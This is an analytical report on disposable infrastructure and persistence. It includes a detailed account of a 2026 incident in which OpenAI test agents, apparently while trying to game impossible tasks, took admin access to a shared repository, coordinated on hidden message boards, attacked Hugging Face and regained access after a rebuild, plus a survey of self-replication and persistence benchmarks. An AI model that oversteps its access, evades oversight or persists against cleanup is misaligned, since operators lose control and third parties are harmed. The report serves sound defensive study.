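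System administrators arrived at the same practice because they were afraid to change their own servers, which years of hurried repairs had left with undocumented settings. *Phoenix Server* (2012) recommended that administrators "virtually burn down" their servers regularly and rebuild them from scratch. The next year, *Immutable Server* (2013) described servers that nobody modifies after deployment. Ten days later, *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code* (Fowler, 2013) gave immutable infrastructure its name. Fowler wanted systems that people could upgrade without fear, and the post does not mention intruders.

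Justin Smith, who worked on cloud security at the software company Pivotal, applied the administrators' methods to security in 2016. Smith's essay, *The Three R's of Enterprise Security*, recommends rotating credentials every few minutes or hours, "repaving" every server and application from a known good state every few hours, and repairing vulnerable software within hours of a patch coming out. Smith reasoned that a serious intrusion needs time, credentials and badly configured or unpatched software, and that each measure makes one of these scarcer. Smith openly favours Pivotal's products in the essay, but even those did not yet offer regular repaving as a default option, and their automatic credential rotation was unfinished.

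*NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) summarizes the American standards agency's guidance on containers, Special Publication 800-190 (NIST, 2017). In the normal process it describes, developers build an image, a package of the files a program needs. They test it, sign it and put it in a registry, a store for finished images. A program called an orchestrator copies the image into a new container and starts it. To change anything, the developers build a new image, and the orchestrator destroys the old container and starts another.

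### What replacement guarantees

Replacing a machine removes everything an intruder wrote to it, even if nobody has detected the intruder, as long as the new image is clean and the system that deploys it is sound. This is a major advantage over the clean-ups that some malware survived because the owners never knew it was there.

Replacement can also be quick. *Don't Wait to be Breached!* (Torkura, Meinel and Kratzke, 2019) found that replacing a virtual machine while an application kept running took a median of 81 seconds on Amazon's cloud and ten minutes on Microsoft's, the slowest of the four systems tested. Even at ten minutes each, an operator replacing one machine at a time could replace 144 a day. By comparison, the median intruder in 2016 went unnoticed for 99 days, according to industry figures cited in the paper.

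However, the guarantee covers only the layer that operators replace. An intruder that has escaped from a container to its host machine is still there when a new container starts. Similarly, a virtual machine runs on physical hardware, whose firmware stays in place even when the power is off. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) adds that owners may rarely or never update this firmware.

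*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018, SP 800-193) describes ways to protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that occur and recover from them. A computer may have tens or hundreds of chips with programmable firmware, according to Regenscheid's 2017 draft. These include the graphics processors that AI companies buy in bulk. Recovery restores only the firmware and its critical data, so operators still have to replace the software that runs on it. Recovery normally begins when something detects corruption or an authorised person orders it, so unlike scheduled replacement, it usually depends on somebody or something noticing a problem.

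### Long stays and short tasks

Suppose operators replace a machine every 24 hours and an intrusion begins at a random time between replacements. The time left until the next replacement is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 24 hours, so it averages 12 hours. Replacement cuts off a three-hour task only if less than three hours remain, which has a probability of 3/24, or one in eight.

More generally, if the interval is *T* hours and the task needs *d* uninterrupted hours, the chance of cutting it off is *d*/*T*, or 100% if *d* is longer than *T*.

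| Length of the task | Chance of cutting it off with replacement every 24 hours | Chance with replacement every 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 4% |
| 3 hours | 12.5% | 75% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 100% |
| 7 days | 100% | 100% |

Replacing infrastructure daily is therefore very effective against an intruder that needs long-term access. An intruder that would otherwise have stayed for 99 days now has 12 hours on average, about 1/200 of the time. But one that can copy or delete a database in ten minutes will almost always finish before the next replacement.

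The calculation also assumes that the intruder arrives only once. Torkura and colleagues point out that a new machine has the same vulnerabilities as the one it replaced, so the intruder may be able to return in the same way. If getting back in takes an hour, an intruder would control a machine that is replaced daily for 23 hours out of 24. Replacing the machine every two hours would reduce this to one hour in every two, but wouldn't end the intrusion.

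*Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues, 2026) tested such a contest using software from the Dutch research organisation TNO that restarts a container when it recognises an attack. In ten runs of each of two attacks on a deliberately vulnerable web application, the software detected the first attack after three to four seconds on average. The restart took nearly ten seconds more and removed the malicious code every time, but the attack then worked again because the vulnerability was still there. Gijsen and colleagues say the contest "would run indefinitely" unless someone removed the attacker's way in, for example with a patch.

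When the attack was repeated more often in the experiment, restarts slowed down after the fifth because Kubernetes, the orchestrator, delays containers that restart too often. This delay is sensible for faulty programs but hinders the defence. According to the mathematical model, to keep at least three of four containers working and clean on average, the software would have to check every three seconds against an attacker who needed a minute to get in and 15 seconds to spread. If getting in took ten minutes, a check every 18 seconds would be enough. The attacks in the experiment were fixed scripts written by people, so the results provide little evidence about an AI agent that changes its approach after each restart.

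An AI agent also keeps what it has learned when a company replaces a server the agent has broken into, because its transcript is on another machine and contains the steps that worked. The company can fix the vulnerability, but only whoever runs the agent can stop the harness.

Torkura and colleagues tried to make it harder for an intruder to return by changing the application as well as the machine. They automatically translated some of the application's parts into other programming languages. In a demonstration application, this reduced the number of weaknesses a scanner found in the main entry point from 94 to 24. But the images for two other parts had more known vulnerabilities than before, so this approach can also introduce new weaknesses.

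For a company with many machines, the order of replacement matters too. Torkura and colleagues chose machines at random because an intruder could predict a fixed rotation. With 432 machines and one replacement every ten minutes, a fixed rotation replaces every machine within 72 hours, but under random choice any given machine has about a 37% chance of not being replaced in that time. Operators could avoid most of this problem by replacing every machine once per round and shuffling the order each time.

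An intruder that spreads between machines may outlast either method, as the epidemic model in the previous section suggests. Suppose each copy makes one new copy a day on a randomly chosen machine, and a fixed rotation replaces every machine once every 72 hours. A newly infected machine then has an average of 36 hours left, enough to make 1.5 new copies, so the infection can grow. With a 24-hour rotation, it has an average of 12 hours left, enough for only half a new copy, so the infection dies out. A daily rotation can therefore stop a population of intruders from persisting, even though it rarely interrupts a three-hour task.

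### Where state remains

Most applications have to keep some data, such as a shop's orders. Chandramouli and colleagues therefore advise operators to store data outside containers, so that when a new version takes over, "all data is still available". That includes any data an intruder has altered. Other parts of the system also have to outlast individual machines, and each needs its own defence.

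| Where state remains | Why replacing machines does not clear it | What defenders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Image registry | New machines start from the images in it | Sign images after testing and refuse any without a valid signature |
| Deployment system | It builds and starts the new machines | Restrict who can change it, and rebuild it from a trusted copy too |
| Caches and package repositories | They save work by keeping files between jobs | Separate them by job where possible, and empty them regularly |
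| Databases and attached storage | Each new machine needs the data | Keep backups that the application cannot alter |
| Secrets, such as passwords and keys | They work from other machines | Issue credentials that expire quickly, and revoke them after an incident |

Caches can connect otherwise separate jobs, as the shared package repository at OpenAI did in July 2026. They are easy to overlook because they seem like only a convenience.

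The same calculation applies to machines and to credentials with a fixed lifetime. If a key lasts 24 hours and an intruder copies it at a random time, it works for another 12 hours on average. Expiry limits the damage only if the intruder cannot also obtain the next key.

Disposable machines leave an intruder with fewer places to persist, and defenders can concentrate on those. But a compromise in one of those places can be far more serious than a compromise of one server. If somebody tampers with the image for a thousand servers that the orchestrator replaces every day, all thousand will be running the tampered version within 24 hours. Until somebody corrects the image, replacing the servers more often would only spread the tampered version faster.

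### Agents that users want to last

Developers have been making AI agents more persistent, even as operators have made machines more disposable. An assistant needs persistence to remember a user's preferences and deal with email overnight. According to its documentation, OpenClaw, the open-source framework described earlier, stores an agent's long-term memory in text files, connects the agent to the user's messaging accounts, and wakes it at regular intervals to check whether anything needs attention. Among commercial products, Anthropic introduced a memory tool for Claude in September 2025 that lets an agent save files in one conversation and read them in later ones.

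The user has agreed to this persistence and can normally end it, so it is not a loss of control. But it does make replacement less effective. Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction and saves the instruction in its memory. Even if the operator destroys the agent's container every night, the next container loads the hidden instruction with the rest of the memory files, because the agent needs them to be useful to the user.

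*Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (2025), from the non-profit security foundation OWASP, calls this danger memory poisoning. It recommends that operators check what agents store, keep sessions separate, clean the memory regularly, and save snapshots they can restore. Snapshots work better the sooner somebody notices the problem. If operators keep 30 days of snapshots and find a planted note after ten, they can restore a clean version, and the user loses ten days of legitimate memories. If they find it after 45 days, every snapshot contains the note, and somebody has to judge each entry in the memory or delete it all. Operators can compare a server's files with a trusted image, but they have no trusted copy of what an agent ought to remember.

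A personal agent with standing access to accounts may legitimately start by itself and use several of them, much as an intruder with persistence does. Security teams that allow such agents have to make exceptions for them, and those exceptions make it harder to detect an intruder or an agent that goes beyond its instructions. Operators could give the agent access to one account at a time and have that access expire after each task. The user would then have to approve every renewal, and people use agents to avoid that kind of chore.

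### What replacement costs

Frequent replacement is not always worthwhile. *Markov Decision Process to Enforce Moving Target Defence Policies* (2019) takes the rotating servers that Bangalore and Sood had tested and models their defence as a repeated choice between waiting and resetting. Resetting was the better choice only when it put little burden on the defender or when an attack could do great damage. An attack on a company's model weights could easily do that much damage, but an attack on an ordinary website might not.

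One drawback of destroying a machine is that operators lose the evidence in its working memory and in any logs stored on it. They may never learn how the intruder got in, in which case they can't fix the vulnerability and the next machine will have it too. A panel organised by the technology site InfoQ discussed whether replacement had become so easy that people would stop looking for the cause of a fault. *Immutable Server* suggests sending log files to a central server. This preserves much of the evidence, but *About being the Tortoise or the Hare?* (2018) warns that an attacker could delete some of it even in a very short time. After an incident with an AI agent, operators would do better to isolate the machine and copy its contents before replacing it, and to keep the agent's full transcript. Gijsen and colleagues are working on software that would collect such evidence automatically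 before each restart.

Frequent replacement also slows everyday work. Akamai, a cloud company, notes in a guide that even a small fix requires a full redeployment, and that more frequent replacement may use more computing resources. Replacing too many machines at once can overload the rest. Torkura and colleagues recommend their method only for applications that keep their state in a few separate services, which excludes many older systems.

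AI companies would find it particularly hard to replace machines often during research jobs that run for weeks. Suppose a job needs three weeks (504 hours) of computing, and that saving its state, replacing the machines and loading the state again takes 15 minutes. Replacing the machines daily would interrupt the job 20 times and add five hours (about 1%), while replacing them hourly would interrupt it 503 times and add about 126 hours (25%). A company could probably accept a 1% delay but would be very unlikely to accept 25%, so long research jobs are likely to run on machines that last for a day or more.

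The saved state also passes from each set of machines to the next. For a training run, it includes the unfinished model's weights. If an intruder alters the weights, or the data the job will use next, the new machines continue from the altered version. Operators can check whether a file has changed since the job saved it, but not whether the job was already compromised at that point. As with an agent's memory, they have no trusted original to compare the weights against, because the job itself produces them.

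## What survived each clean-up in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI gave each agent in its July 2026 test a separate container, but all the containers drew their software from one long-running package repository. Agents left material in that repository that connected runs OpenAI had meant to keep apart. OpenAI cleaned up twice, in early July and again from 19 July, and Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems in between. The incident therefore offers three chances to see what lasted, what removed it and what came back. The two main accounts, both from 26 August, are OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation by Greenblatt of Redwood Research, with Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR.

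### The first board and the first clean-up

Agents began writing files to the repository in April. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a request for it there, hoping an agent elsewhere had a copy. By the next day, other agents exploring the repository were finding such notes and adding their own. The agents needed no special access, because the permissions that let them install software also let them write to the repository.

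On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity test became administrators of the repository and created two administrator accounts. Three days later, they were running their own programs inside it.

The accounts lasted almost nine days, partly because of a human decision. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to the test and its improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' traffic overwhelmed the repository late on 4 July, and staff investigating the outage the next day found signs of an intrusion.

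OpenAI took the repository offline that day, kept its contents as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. It then blocked the weakness the agents had used in June and brought a rebuilt version online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. According to Greenblatt and colleagues, OpenAI attested that the new version started empty, without any of the old messages. This clean-up was thorough by the standards of disposable infrastructure, and three attempts to reach outside sites through the new repository failed around midday.

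But the incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. They had dealt with a break-in, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

### What came back after the rebuild

At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached a public website. That was just under 47 hours after the rebuild, but the figure makes the rebuild look sturdier than it was, because the cybersecurity tests were paused for much of that time. The earliest runs in the outside investigators' records began at about 21:00 on 7 July, only three hours before the connection. (OpenAI does not identify the run that made it, so three hours is a rough guide.)

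Agents started a new message board later the same day. OpenAI dates the first entry to 16:01, while the investigators put the first real message on the main board at about 23:00. The agent that posted that message had discovered seven hours earlier that it could write there and had been making test entries, so both times may refer to the same board. Other agents had already started a smaller board by about 17:00, which the founder of the main board did not know about.

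As far as anyone has reported, none of the old notes survived the rebuild. Afterwards, the agents used a different route to the internet and a different place for their messages. Either they had learned something in training that the rebuild could not erase, or they worked out what to do again from scratch.

OpenAI points out that it had trained these agents while the earlier board and internet access existed. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of that training to 11 June, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. In that case, a habit in the agents' weights survived the clean-up.

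The transcripts look more like rediscovery than habit. The founder thought of leaving messages only after hours of probing, when it had concluded that its task was impossible. Agents that found the board expressed astonishment, and one wrote "We've found other agents!" in its reasoning. This does not rule out a habit, since training can make a model more likely to try something without giving it a memory of having done so before. Comparing the model with a version trained without the board would help separate the two explanations. Greenblatt and colleagues could not do this because they lacked access to the main model, and the scope of their work did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

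With so many agents, even a weak tendency to start a board would have been enough to produce one. As an invented example, suppose that a developer starts 20,000 agents and that each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of starting a board where none exists. About 20 would then be expected to start one, and the chance that none would is about two in a billion. To get the chance of a new board below 10%, the developer would have to reduce each agent's chance to roughly one in 190,000. Real agents do not act independently, but at least two groups started boards separately on 8 July.

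### Work that outlived its agents

About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in this round of tests used the main board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of these attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The clearest case of one agent passing work to another began about ten hours after the founder started the board, when a newcomer announced that it had the same task and a much larger budget. The founder decided that the newcomer could take over its research, and posted a compressed file of its findings. After reading the file, the newcomer noted that it could skip a check its "predecessor" had already made. It later became one of the main organisers, and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents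 that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

The board also preserved work when an agent's container crashed and reset, which returned the agent to an earlier state and wiped its recent transcript. Its messages stayed on the board, and one agent puzzled over posts it had written but could not remember. Some agents began saving copies of their notes on the board as a precaution. Greenblatt and colleagues estimate that, after the agents found the board, they lost 3–4% of their activity to resets.

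Agents had much less control over their own survival. They tried to predict the resets and repeatedly got them wrong. When one volunteered to trigger a reset, its run ended and it never reported back. The others warned one another not to repeat the experiment.

The agents were better at protecting files. Two agents each agreed to watch a file the other had stored and restore it if it disappeared, apparently so that the files would survive if either agent crashed or stopped. In another case, a shared file vanished while the agent responsible for it was silent. A teammate with a copy said it would restore the file, waited for objections, and then restored it. The first agent later returned and thanked it. This resembles population persistence on a very small scale, although the files lasted rather than the agents.

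Nearly a quarter of the files the agents stored on the board may have been unusable. The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them (77%). The rest seemed incomplete or damaged, though the agents that wrote them may have been able to read some.

It is hard to say how much of the agents' success depended on the board lasting. The investigators thought the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. But hundreds of agents were running at the same time, and the founder was still active when it handed over its notes, so a board that deleted every message after an hour would still have supported much of this collaboration. Lasting storage mattered more to the agents that OpenAI launched later, on 10 and 11 July, which could start from several days of accumulated work.

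### How the attack on Hugging Face ended

The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of 11 July. OpenAI says they went from one such server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Replacing those servers once a day would have given Hugging Face only about an even chance of interrupting the agents during that time, by the same calculation as in the previous section.

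At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Greenblatt and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that something outside the agents' control ended the runs. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The remaining agents still had access to the notes, stolen credentials and tools, but they did not bring the attack back to its earlier scale. They may also have had less reason to continue, since they had found little that helped them cheat on their tasks.

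Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of them assumed the failure was temporary and decided to wait, while another reported to the board that its credential no longer worked. OpenAI told the investigators that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was that day, so this clean-up apparently worked the first time. It was also the easiest of the three, because most of the attackers had already stopped.

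Some of what the agents did at Hugging Face might have lasted longer. They ran code on 41 of its servers, including a small program that kept checking for new instructions, though OpenAI does not say the program could survive a restart. They also proposed a change to the company's private code, but the proposal was closed unmerged. The Italian technology firm noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* labels the last day "exfiltration, persistence and cleanup" in its summary of Hugging Face's own timeline, which suggests that Hugging Face saw some attempt to keep access. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

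Shutting the agents out did not recover what they had taken, including four private code repositories. They had also stored material in an account at a third company, beyond the reach of either company's clean-up. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among those files, contacted Hugging Face, and learned that it had already replaced two of them. From this, the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

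### The return on 19 July

On 13 July, agents had also regained administrator access to OpenAI's rebuilt repository, one week after it came into service. Nobody at the company noticed. Some of the material the agents had used remained in a part of the repository's storage that any agent could read.

Six days later, agents in a separate test found the leftover material. They were running on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's later model Astra. The material let them make themselves administrators again and keep issuing themselves new credentials. OpenAI says that for this reason they "did not need to maintain a persistent implant in the target".

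An implant is a program that an intruder leaves on a machine to get back in. The remark shows that host persistence was unnecessary, but not that every kind of persistence was. Stored notes and access both lasted, and they worked for agents that had not created them. To end this kind of persistence, OpenAI had to clear the storage and change the keys that the old material depended on, so that it no longer worked.

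However, OpenAI had not tried to clean up this material, because it did not know there was anything to clean. The material had survived the end of the runs that produced it and a change of model, which is a weaker test than the rebuild of 6 July. As far as anyone knows, that rebuild left no usable notes or credentials behind.

This time OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents took control of the cluster that hosted the repository and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Each additional hour could make the clean-up much longer, because OpenAI would have to replace every secret the agents had read.

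### The final clean-up

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and shut down six containers or groups of containers that agents had started. OpenAI replaced the software on the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. It blocked the test from running, cut the research containers off from outside networks, and eventually removed the package repository from that environment.

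By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the family of research models and locked down the weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, still in light use and shut that down too.

| What lasted | For how long | What ended it |
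|---|---|---|
| Notes on the first board | Nearly eight weeks, from 12 May to 5 July | OpenAI took the repository offline and replaced it with an empty one |
| Two administrator accounts from June | Almost nine days | The same replacement |
| Access to Hugging Face's systems | About two days, from 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face cut the agents off |
| Notes on the main second board | About 11 days, from 8 to 20 July | OpenAI disabled the repositories |
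| Material that gave administrator access | About a week, from 13 to 20 July | OpenAI blocked access to the repository and rebuilt the systems behind it |
| An administrator account created on 19 July | About eight hours | Responders deleted it |
| The research models, in use | Until 23 July, and in one case 29 July | OpenAI stopped the runs and locked down the weights |

The last checkpoint is a small detail, but it bears on how well a developer can carry out a shutdown. OpenAI took six days longer to find it than to stop the rest, even with a company-wide response under way and no opponent trying to mislead the search. Nothing suggests that an AI system had hidden it or kept it running.

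### Persistence or repetition

The case against treating this as a serious failure of control is that the agents depended on OpenAI throughout. They made no copies of themselves, so their reproduction rate in the epidemic model described earlier was zero, and the population lasted only because the company kept starting more agents. Activity collapsed when many runs ended at once on 12 July. OpenAI was able to stop everything when it finally decided to, and neither investigation describes agents resisting. By the definition used here, the incident was contained, though OpenAI could have contained it weeks earlier. It also wasn't a rogue deployment of the kind Cotra forecasts, because people had launched every agent involved.

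After OpenAI's rebuild, a remedy that normally works, agents were back on the internet within about two days and were administrators again within a week. The evidence suggests that they gained this access anew rather than through something that had survived the rebuild. OpenAI had restarted the same kind of test, including many impossible tasks, with a model trained while the earlier board was in use. It had also connected the model to the same kind of repository, which turned out to have other unknown weaknesses.

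The difference had little practical importance for OpenAI, at least at first. An outside intruder evicted on 6 July would have had to find a way back in, whereas OpenAI readmitted its own agents the next day as a matter of routine. But searching the systems again does not stop a behaviour that recurs by itself. To prevent that, the company has to change the model or the test, or at least stop running that model on that test.

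The incident contains one fairly clear case of persistence across runs, on 19 July. An earlier recurrence, which led to the attack on Hugging Face, probably involved no persistence in the repository. A perfect clean-up on 5 and 6 July would therefore have prevented that attack only if OpenAI had also understood why the agents were doing this and kept the test switched off.

Neither account provides evidence about self-exfiltration. OpenAI mentions weights only when describing how it locked them down and moved the saved versions into restricted storage, and Greenblatt and colleagues do not discuss copying them. This silence is not proof that the agents could not have taken the weights, or that nobody would have wanted them to. The agents had little reason to take them, because they were trying to fool an automated scoring program and a copy of their own weights would not have helped.

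### A plain engineering failure?

Some security specialists think AI was not the important part of the incident. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a major failure of security operations. OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but let all of them reach a shared component that had network access, which Horatau considers simply bad design. Engineers have dealt with sandbox escapes for over 30 years, and they design modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get out.

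Nearly every entry in the table above survived because storage was shared unnecessarily or because people did not act on a warning. OpenAI accepts part of the criticism and says that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Bad design left the notes available, but they preserved progress only because the agents could read them, understand them and carry on with the work. Earlier test software would have ignored a note in a package repository, however long it stayed there. OpenAI can fix the storage more easily than it can remove the agents' ability to read and reason.

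People were already arguing about how alarmed to be before either report appeared. A week after Hugging Face's disclosure, Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, urged people in cybersecurity to put the incident in perspective, while granting that AI was making genuine advances in offensive security. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. The later evidence on persistence partly supports both views, since the agents' hold on OpenAI's systems was easier to break than the early headlines implied, but OpenAI had to break it more than once.

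### What the outside investigators could not check

The evidence in the investigation by METR and Redwood Research is strongest for 7 to 13 July. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages on the board to the exact action that produced them. They think their records cover a little over 90% of what agents did on the board that week.

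Most of the transcripts were far too long for people to read in full. To go through them, the investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes, and although the investigators did not catch it lying, they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

A more serious limit for the question of persistence is that the investigators saw little of the clean-ups. They saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, and none from 19 July. Greenblatt's summary lists the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and OpenAI's planned remedies as outside the agreed scope. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

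OpenAI is therefore the only source for several key facts, including that the rebuilt repository started empty, that the material found on 19 July dated from the earlier activity, and that the final clean-up was complete. The company had good reason to get these facts right, and it disclosed plenty that was embarrassing. Even so, the investigators worked from a copy of the message board that OpenAI made on 20 July, the day after agents gained the ability to alter it. The investigators found no sign that agents had changed the messages and thought it unlikely, but they could not rule it out.

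## Can present models persist? What the tests show

The agents in the OpenAI incident had no reason to copy their own weights or outlast a shutdown, so the incident is poor evidence about whether they could have. Since 2025, several groups have tested these abilities directly by giving models the task inside a closed network. Their results suggest that current models can sometimes leave behind something that survives a restart, and that some can install a working copy of a model on another machine if nobody is defending that machine. They do much worse against ordinary security controls. None of these groups tested how models would fare against people who spent weeks trying to remove them.

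Researchers count quite different things as persistence, and success with one is weak evidence about the others, so the results are easy to misread. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, lists six kinds, from keeping track of a conversation to keeping credentials after the original interaction ends, and recommends reporting on each separately.

### Persistence as a late stage of replication

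In April 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a suite of 86 tasks in 20 families. *RepliBench* divides the capabilities an agent would need to replicate across the internet into four domains: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, setting up copies on new machines, and persistence. It defines persistence as keeping access to the new machines and staying out of human control for long periods. One persistence task is to build, from a fixed specification, a system for directing a network of machines.

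Black and colleagues tested five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine families on the hardest versions of the tasks. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Researchers have good reason to use a generous measure when looking for early signs of a dangerous ability, but an agent may not get ten attempts if its first failure alerts somebody.

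Models did worse on persistence than these totals suggest. They could rent servers from cloud companies and handle cryptocurrency payments, but AISI's announcement of *RepliBench* reports that they struggled to set up copies on new machines, keep access to those machines, and build a robust, lasting deployment from scratch.

Those results are now out of date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on them, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. The 11 evaluations cover all four domains, so a model could pass 60% overall while doing much worse on persistence. If, hypothetically, three of the 11 tested persistence and a model always failed them, it could still average 60% by succeeding about 83% of the time on the other eight. In the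 third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and still struggled to replicate and to keep access.

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, September 2025) avoids this problem by grading the two abilities separately, with one scale from 0 to 5 for replication and another for persistence. At level 0 for persistence, nothing outlasts the program that started it. At level 1, something keeps running in the background, and at level 2 it starts again on a schedule. At the top level, it survives in the hardware or in the layer of software just above it.

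The benchmark's five tasks go no higher than level 2 on either scale. Eight models attempted all five, and they passed in 26 of the 40 cases (65%). Three models passed all five tasks, so the highest persistence level that Raizada and colleagues report is the highest they tested. Level 2 is not much harder than the restart task that evaluators set GPT-4 in 2023.

Separate scales also have a drawback, because no model had to make a copy somewhere else that would survive. The task that required a copy in a neighbouring container did not require the copy to last, and both persistence tasks stayed on a single machine. A monitoring program recorded what the agents did, but nothing tried to undo it.

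The benchmark's overall score can also mislead, because it rewards speed, stealth and low use of resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but came last with 7.58 out of 100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and tied for first with 52.76. An agent that completes every task is surely more worrying than one that fails three of them, even if it is slower.

### Copying without lasting

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether making copies helps an agent last when something keeps removing the copies (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2026). Their agent acted as a service on a cluster of machines, and they told it to keep the service continuously available. Meanwhile, an automatic process kept reducing the number of running copies, as a company might do to save resources.

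The agent could add copies to the existing group, which the process would keep shrinking, or set up a separate group that the process did not affect. Only setting up a separate group counted as completing the task.

Liu and colleagues tested 21 model variants. Eighteen launched a new copy in at least one run, but only seven ever set up a separate group. On average across all variants, 62% of runs produced a new copy and 12% completed the task. Mistral Small launched copies in every run but never escaped the process that shrank its group, because it kept refilling that same group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had the highest success rate, at 70%.

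In this experiment, the ability to copy was clearly separate from the ability to last. Some agents made far more copies than they needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 80% of its runs but completed the task in only 20%. Outside a laboratory, surplus copies would waste computing power and make the agent easier to notice.

In some ways the experiment makes the agents look more capable than they are. They already had permission to create new groups, and the process followed one rule and never looked for the group an agent had just made, whereas a human administrator probably would have looked for it. But the tested models are also old. The results came out in February 2026, and none of the models is newer than May 2025. Refilling a shrinking group is pointless, and today's models might stop trying it much sooner.

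Later models were better at the copying itself. In the Palisade Research experiment described earlier, Air and colleagues told agents to break into a test machine and install a working model on it. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered a request. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%), a difference much too large to be chance. The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4 over seven months.

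The researchers recorded how far each run got, which makes it possible to see where the improvement came from.

| Model | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights across | Had a copy that answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all broke in easily. Opus 4 mostly failed at moving the weights, Opus 4.5 mostly failed at getting the copied model to run, and Opus 4.6 rarely failed at either. The hardest step changed from one release to the next, and each obstacle had largely disappeared within months. If current scores suggest that persistence is the bottleneck, that conclusion will probably go out of date just as quickly.

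The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model supplied by the researchers. They did not copy themselves, because their own weights were on their developers' servers. Agents running on Qwen models did copy their own weights, and the best of these, the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of runs. The researchers also made the task easier. Besides including the simple weakness mentioned earlier, they named the target machine, gave it suitable hardware, and stored the necessary login details where an intruder could find them.

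A run counted as a success once the copy had answered, so the test did not measure how long copies survived. In one longer demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. This is good evidence of how quickly a chain of copies can grow when no one tries to stop it.

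A population of copies can sometimes succeed even when each copy is unreliable. In a chain of three machines, each with a different weakness, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19%, 9% and 6% of runs. If each copy had only one try, the whole chain would succeed about 0.1% of the time. But a copy that fails can try again. At 6% a try, 12 independent tries give it a better than even chance, and they take at most half a day at up to an hour each. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes this effect in an isolated network, where single agents often failed to break in but the surviving copies kept working through difficult targets until an attack succeeded.

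### Footholds that survive a restart

*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, September 2026) is the most direct test of persistence so far. In each of its 203 main tasks, the agent starts with limited access to an already compromised machine and has to arrange a foothold, a way to stay on the machine or get back into it. The researchers then withdraw the original access and, depending on the task, stop programs or restart services or the whole machine. The agent passes if its foothold still works afterwards and the agent has not damaged the machine's legitimate services.

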